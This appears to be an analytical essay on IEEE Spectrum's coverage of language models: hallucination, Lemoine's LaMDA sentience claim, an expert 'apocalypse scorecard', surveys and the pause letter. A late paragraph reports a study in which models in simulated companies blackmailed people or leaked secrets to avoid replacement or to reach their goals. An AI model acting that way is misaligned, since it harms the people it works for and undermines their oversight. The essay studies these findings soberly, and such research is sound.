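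Sutskever was right that training would make models more truthful, but so far wrong that it would eliminate hallucination. LeCun was right that human feedback would not be enough. His claim that models which write token by token cannot avoid accumulating errors looks wrong, at least where they can check their work. Some of the biggest gains came from models that reason at length and were trained with rewards for correct solutions, an approach neither man had stressed in this exchange. LeCun has not changed his mind. In April 2026 he told an audience that AI "sucks" and that systems which manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

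In O'Brien's article, Emily Bender predicted that even improved models would fail, probably on more obscure matters, where mistakes are harder for readers to notice. That forecast has held up better than her blunter remark there, "This isn't fixable". Kalai and colleagues' account of rarely mentioned facts gives a reason to expect errors on obscure matters.

### Success in spite of the errors

The article's headline, "Hallucinations Could Blunt ChatGPT's Success", was also a forecast. The word "could" makes it a weak one, but it implied that unreliability would hold the product back. Unreliability did not stop people from using chatbots. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users when the article appeared, and as of late 2026 more than a billion people use AI of some kind. That total doesn't show what ChatGPT's share is, or how many more people would use a chatbot they could trust.

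Smith's examples help explain why the errors did not matter more. A programmer who reviews the code can still save time even if some of it is wrong. Accuracy mattered little to some customers. The president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketers, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers new ideas.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, which Spectrum published in January 2025, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human error is fairly predictable, so society has good defences against it. Hospitals count surgical instruments, for example, and casinos rotate their dealers. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, or when tired, and often know when they don't know enough. A language model's mistakes seem random, and the model sounds equally confident whether it is right or absurdly wrong. Schneier and Sanders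 want developers to make models err in more human ways, and they also want new kinds of checks for mistakes.

They overstate how random the errors are. They write that a model might be as likely to fail on calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, but Kalai and colleagues give good reasons to expect errors to be concentrated in rare facts. The point about confidence is stronger, and it explains why readers cannot find errors just by looking for signs of hesitation.

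One check they recommend is to ask a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combine the answers. This exposes guesses that change each time, so it would have worked on Kalai's birthday, where three attempts produced three different dates. It would have failed on another of Kalai and colleagues' questions, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Consistent mistakes like this need a different kind of check. A related model trained to reason spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

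## Sentience and catastrophe: one man's testimony and a tally of opinions

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, began talking to LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, in the fall of 2021 to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech. When he brought up religion, LaMDA's replies mentioned its own rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject. The following April he sent Google executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", and in June he told the Washington Post that he believed it was. Lemoine is an ordained priest. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reported that he had concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and then tried to run experiments to prove it.

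Two Google executives looked into Lemoine's claim and dismissed it. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, after he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and complained about Google to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. It fired him on 22 July for what it called persistent violations of its employment and data security policies, according to Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. Google described the reviews as part of its work on responsible development, which is different from testing for sentience.

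### What the transcript can prove

Lemoine relied mainly on what the model wrote about itself. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) published a long conversation that he and a colleague assembled from several chat sessions. They edited some of their own prompts for readability and marked those edits, but did not change LaMDA's replies.

Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The reply began "Absolutely" and added that LaMDA was "in fact, a person". His question suggested the answer, and any program that has learned from human conversation is likely to agree with such a question, whether or not it has experiences.

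In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) reports that Reed Berkowitz asked GPT-3 the same question with "sentient" changed to "not sentient". The answers on different runs included "That's correct", "Well, I am sentient" and "What do you mean?" GPT-3 was a different model, but Tiku got a similar result from LaMDA itself when she asked if it ever thought of itself as a person and the answer was no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. That explanation damages his own case, because it accounts equally well for the answers he got.

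The transcript has other problems. One reply describes going days without talking to anyone and starting to feel lonely, but another shortly afterwards states that LaMDA does not have the days of separation that make humans lonely. Lemoine himself pointed out that LaMDA had described being in a classroom, which he knew had not happened. When asked for proof of its feelings, LaMDA generated the claim that its code contained variables for tracking emotions. Lemoine answered that the network had billions of adjustable numbers and nobody knew how to find feelings among them.

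A short calculation shows how little a "yes" to his question is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that LaMDA is sentient. A sentient system would say yes 95 percent of the time, and a system with no experiences 90 percent of the time, because it has learned how such conversations go. By Bayes' rule, the probability after hearing a yes is

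(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0105

The person's estimate has risen from 1 percent to 1.05 percent. A claim of sentience would be much stronger evidence if the system had not been trained on any text about consciousness. Chalmers explains that the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Ed Turner proposed a test with that condition. If only 1 percent of systems without experiences would make the claim in that case, the same calculation gives 49 percent. LaMDA could not meet the condition because its training text was full of people discussing their inner lives.

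### No agreed test

Rejecting Lemoine's evidence does not prove that LaMDA had no experiences. The philosopher Chalmers notes that consciousness has no standard operational definition, so there is no agreed performance that would show a system has it. In Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient*, the neuroscientist Giandomenico Iannetti makes a similar point about awareness of one's own existence, a more demanding property. He knew of no "metric" for it in an AI system, and said nobody could demonstrate it beyond doubt even in humans.

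Iannetti still ruled out consciousness in LaMDA, partly because it had no body to explore the world with. Chalmers doubts that a body is necessary. He argues that a mind without senses could still reason about mathematics or its own existence, and that developers were already connecting language models to cameras and robots. He found no strong evidence that the models of 2022 were conscious, but thought their range of abilities gave some limited reason to take the idea seriously.

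Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that almost all the AI researchers who commented on Twitter agreed that LaMDA was not sentient. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim that it was "nonsense on stilts". They were right that imitation explains the transcript, but Google's further claim that there was "lots of evidence" against sentience is harder to defend. Its spokesperson explained how a model could produce such replies by imitating millions of sentences. That removes a reason to believe LaMDA was sentient, but it isn't evidence that it wasn't.

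### The charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, were not surprised by the affair. Their "Stochastic Parrots" paper had warned that people would see a mind behind fluent text. In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) argued that excitement about sentience drew attention away from discriminatory output, undocumented training data and exploitative labour. They added that calling a product sentient shifts blame for its faults from the company to an imaginary independent being.

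They also blamed the industry for encouraging the idea. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two executives who had rejected Lemoine's claim, had just written in the Economist that neural networks were making strides toward consciousness. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had tweeted in February 2022 that large networks "may be slightly conscious".

Lemoine's own story gives their argument some support. Fortune (2022) reported an interview he gave after his dismissal, in which he said that LaMDA was biased against people of some races and religions and that its builders were blind to such problems. He had originally set out to check for this bias. Anyone with access to the model could have tested for it by counting outputs, as other researchers had done with GPT-3, but he became famous for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, which nobody could test.

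Gebru and Mitchell did not measure whether attention to sentience reduced attention to bias. They also assume that chatbots are not sentient. If a chatbot could suffer, mistreating it would be a present harm too.

### Spectrum on machine consciousness

No Spectrum article on Lemoine turned up in searches. The magazine came closest to the subject ten months later, in *Neuro expert Christof Koch weighs AI progress against its potential threats* (2023). Its introduction mentions "scattered musings" that GPT-4 was a step toward machine consciousness and, "more ridiculously", that it was already "slightly conscious".

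"Ridiculously" is a strong word for a question without an agreed test. Koch was a good person to ask because his views don't fit easily with either Lemoine's or the magazine's. He favours integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. According to Science News' *'Then I Am Myself the World' ponders what it means to be*, he argues that other animals are conscious and that even computers could be. Under this theory, a researcher would have to examine the machine's physical structure, because a transcript, however moving, couldn't show whether the machine was conscious.

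Much of the interview concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Koch called the term ill defined because nobody has a good definition of intelligence, but he said that fewer and fewer people were arguing that AGI would never arrive.

### The scorecard

In June 2023, IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse Scorecard* sorted 22 prominent people by whether they thought language models would lead to AGI and whether they thought AGI threatened civilization. At one extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, saw GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. At the other, Rodney Brooks thought AGI was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier. On catastrophe, the editors contrasted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that an AGI far beyond human ability would probably destroy civilization, with Yann LeCun, who they said rejected such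 scenarios as "sci-fi twaddle".

The introduction also describes researchers between these extremes, who worried that AI would disrupt employment, worsen bias and spread propaganda on a massive scale. It continues: "Worrisome? Yes, extremely so. Apocalyptic? No." In context, this is the middle group's view in the editors' words, not a finding of the scorecard, which has no overall verdict. The editors may well have agreed, since they did not distance themselves from this view, but they did not say so.

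According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, the table listed eight of the 22 as believing that language models can lead to AGI, and four (18 percent) as believing that AGI could lead to doomsday. The editors chose the names for prominence, so the 18 percent can't be generalized to the field. Even a random sample of 22 would be compatible with anything from about 5 to 40 percent of experts.

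A designed survey avoids some of these problems. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues and asked respondents to estimate probabilities.

| | The scorecard | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 2,778 |
| Selection | Editors picked well-known names | Authors at six venues; about 15 percent of those invited replied |
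| Material | Public statements, sorted by editors | Answers to fixed questions |
| Catastrophe | 4 people thought AGI could lead to doomsday | Median probability of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording |

Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, again depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This need not contradict the scorecard. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would answer no if asked whether disaster is likely and yes if asked whether it is possible. The scorecard lists only yes, no or maybe, so it doesn't show this difference, which matters when the disaster is extinction.

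Grace and colleagues also measured how much the phrasing mattered. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about the full automation of every occupation, that date moved to 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the respondents' forecasts cannot be very reliable. The low response rate is another weakness, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

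The survey also suggests that people can worry about present and future dangers at the same time. Eighty-six percent of respondents thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of them must also have assigned a real probability to extinction.

A different choice of experts can just as easily give the opposite impression from the scorecard's. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It's campaign against superintelligent AI, collects warnings from prominent scientists. It also cites a 2022 survey of 738 researchers in which 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey is better evidence than the quotations, for the same reasons that Grace and colleagues' survey is better evidence than the scorecard.

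### The pause letter

The scorecard followed public warnings in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) observed that the letter divided AI's critics from one another as well as from its supporters.

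The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that researchers whose work the letter cited had attacked it. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied in a joint statement that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what they built. Bender separately called the letter a "hot mess", according to *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*, partly because she thought talk of doom made AI companies seem more powerful than they are. She may have been right that the letter gave the companies useful publicity, but that doesn't affect whether its warning was true.

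Signatures were also poor evidence of what people believed. When researchers later interviewed 37 signatories, many had neither expected nor wanted an actual pause. Editors who sort people by their public statements can easily misjudge their views.

Spectrum's scorecard credited the letter with making AI safety "a water cooler conversation", though it had not led to a pause. An article on jobs was more dismissive. It concluded, as quoted in Belshaw's *The future of AI will always be more than six months away*, that a future in which "we automate away all the jobs" is more than six months off. That is surely true, but the signatories had not predicted full automation within six months, which was the length of the pause they proposed.

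### Brooks on GPT-4

In *Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already* (Zorpette, 2023), Brooks explained why he was unimpressed. He argued that people mistake performance for competence because they infer general ability from one success, which works with other people but not with machines. If a person looks at a photograph and says it shows people playing Frisbee in a park, a listener can assume that the person also knows whether a Frisbee is edible and roughly how far it flies. The listener can't assume this of a program that produces the same caption.

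He told Spectrum that GPT-4 and similar systems had no underlying model of the world, only "correlation between language", as Tangermann reported. When he used language models for obscure programming problems, he said, the answers were confident but wrong half the time, and he could spend two or three hours following a bad hint.

The warning about performance and competence is still a good reason to distrust claims of sentience as well as general intelligence, because in both cases an observer sees fluent text and assumes the rest of a human mind. But Brooks drew too strong a conclusion from it. After the AI proofs of 2026, it is hard to argue that the field is no closer to AGI than it was in 1993.

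Brooks wrote 12 monthly columns for Spectrum from mid-2021 to mid-2022 (*My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*), and the IEEE was awarding him a medal when Zorpette interviewed him. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he had already told the magazine's readers that nearly every successful use of AI either keeps a person involved or puts little at stake if the system makes a mistake. In March 2023, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, he rejected predictions of both imminent superintelligence and the end of the world, but expected a lot of damage alongside some valuable tools.

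### How the magazine weighed the risks

Spectrum's known articles from 2021 and 2022 on the dangers of language models dealt with present harms. They covered GPT-3's toxic output and Gebru's case for more careful research. In 2023 the balance shifted toward AGI and catastrophe. The articles on hallucination and jobs concerned practical effects, but the scorecard and the interviews with Koch, Brooks and OpenAI's Jan Leike all discussed AGI or catastrophe. The scorecard's format added to the shift because its editors summarised opinion on language models, AGI and "civilizational havoc", while mentioning worry about bias in the introduction without tallying opinions on it.

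The tone was much more sceptical than the number of articles suggests. The Koch introduction criticises "wild assertions" and "misguided dread". *Spectrum's Top AI Stories of 2023*, a year-end list, says that "important and credible people freaked out" that spring. It calls alignment "legitimately an important issue", but describes Leike's subject as "a problem that doesn't yet exist" because superintelligent systems did not exist.

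In 2023 the magazine published more articles about speculative risks than about present harms, but treated the present harms as more credible. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, because researchers had counted toxic outputs and examined false answers, whereas the case for catastrophe rested on arguments and forecasts. The weak point was the choice of interviewees. Of those in the known interviews, only Leike argued at length for worrying about superintelligence, and he worked for a company trying to build it.

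Researchers have since begun to test models for dangerous behaviour directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send email on their own. When blackmail or leaking secrets was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach an assigned goal, models from every developer did such things at least some of the time. The results show that alignment can fail well before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the phrase about a problem that doesn't yet exist is out of date. They do not show how often an ordinary user would see this behaviour, because the researchers designed the scenarios to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use.

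Blackmail in a simulation is still far from the end of civilization, so tests of this kind are much weaker evidence against "Apocalyptic? No".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), take a position close to the scorecard's middle group. They distinguish progress in AI capabilities from adoption, which they expect to take decades because people and organizations change slowly. Their main policy aim is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. If they are right about the pace, people will have time to find and fix many alignment failures. Their argument is weaker for harm that doesn't depend on wide adoption, such as damage from a single capable system that its developer cannot control.
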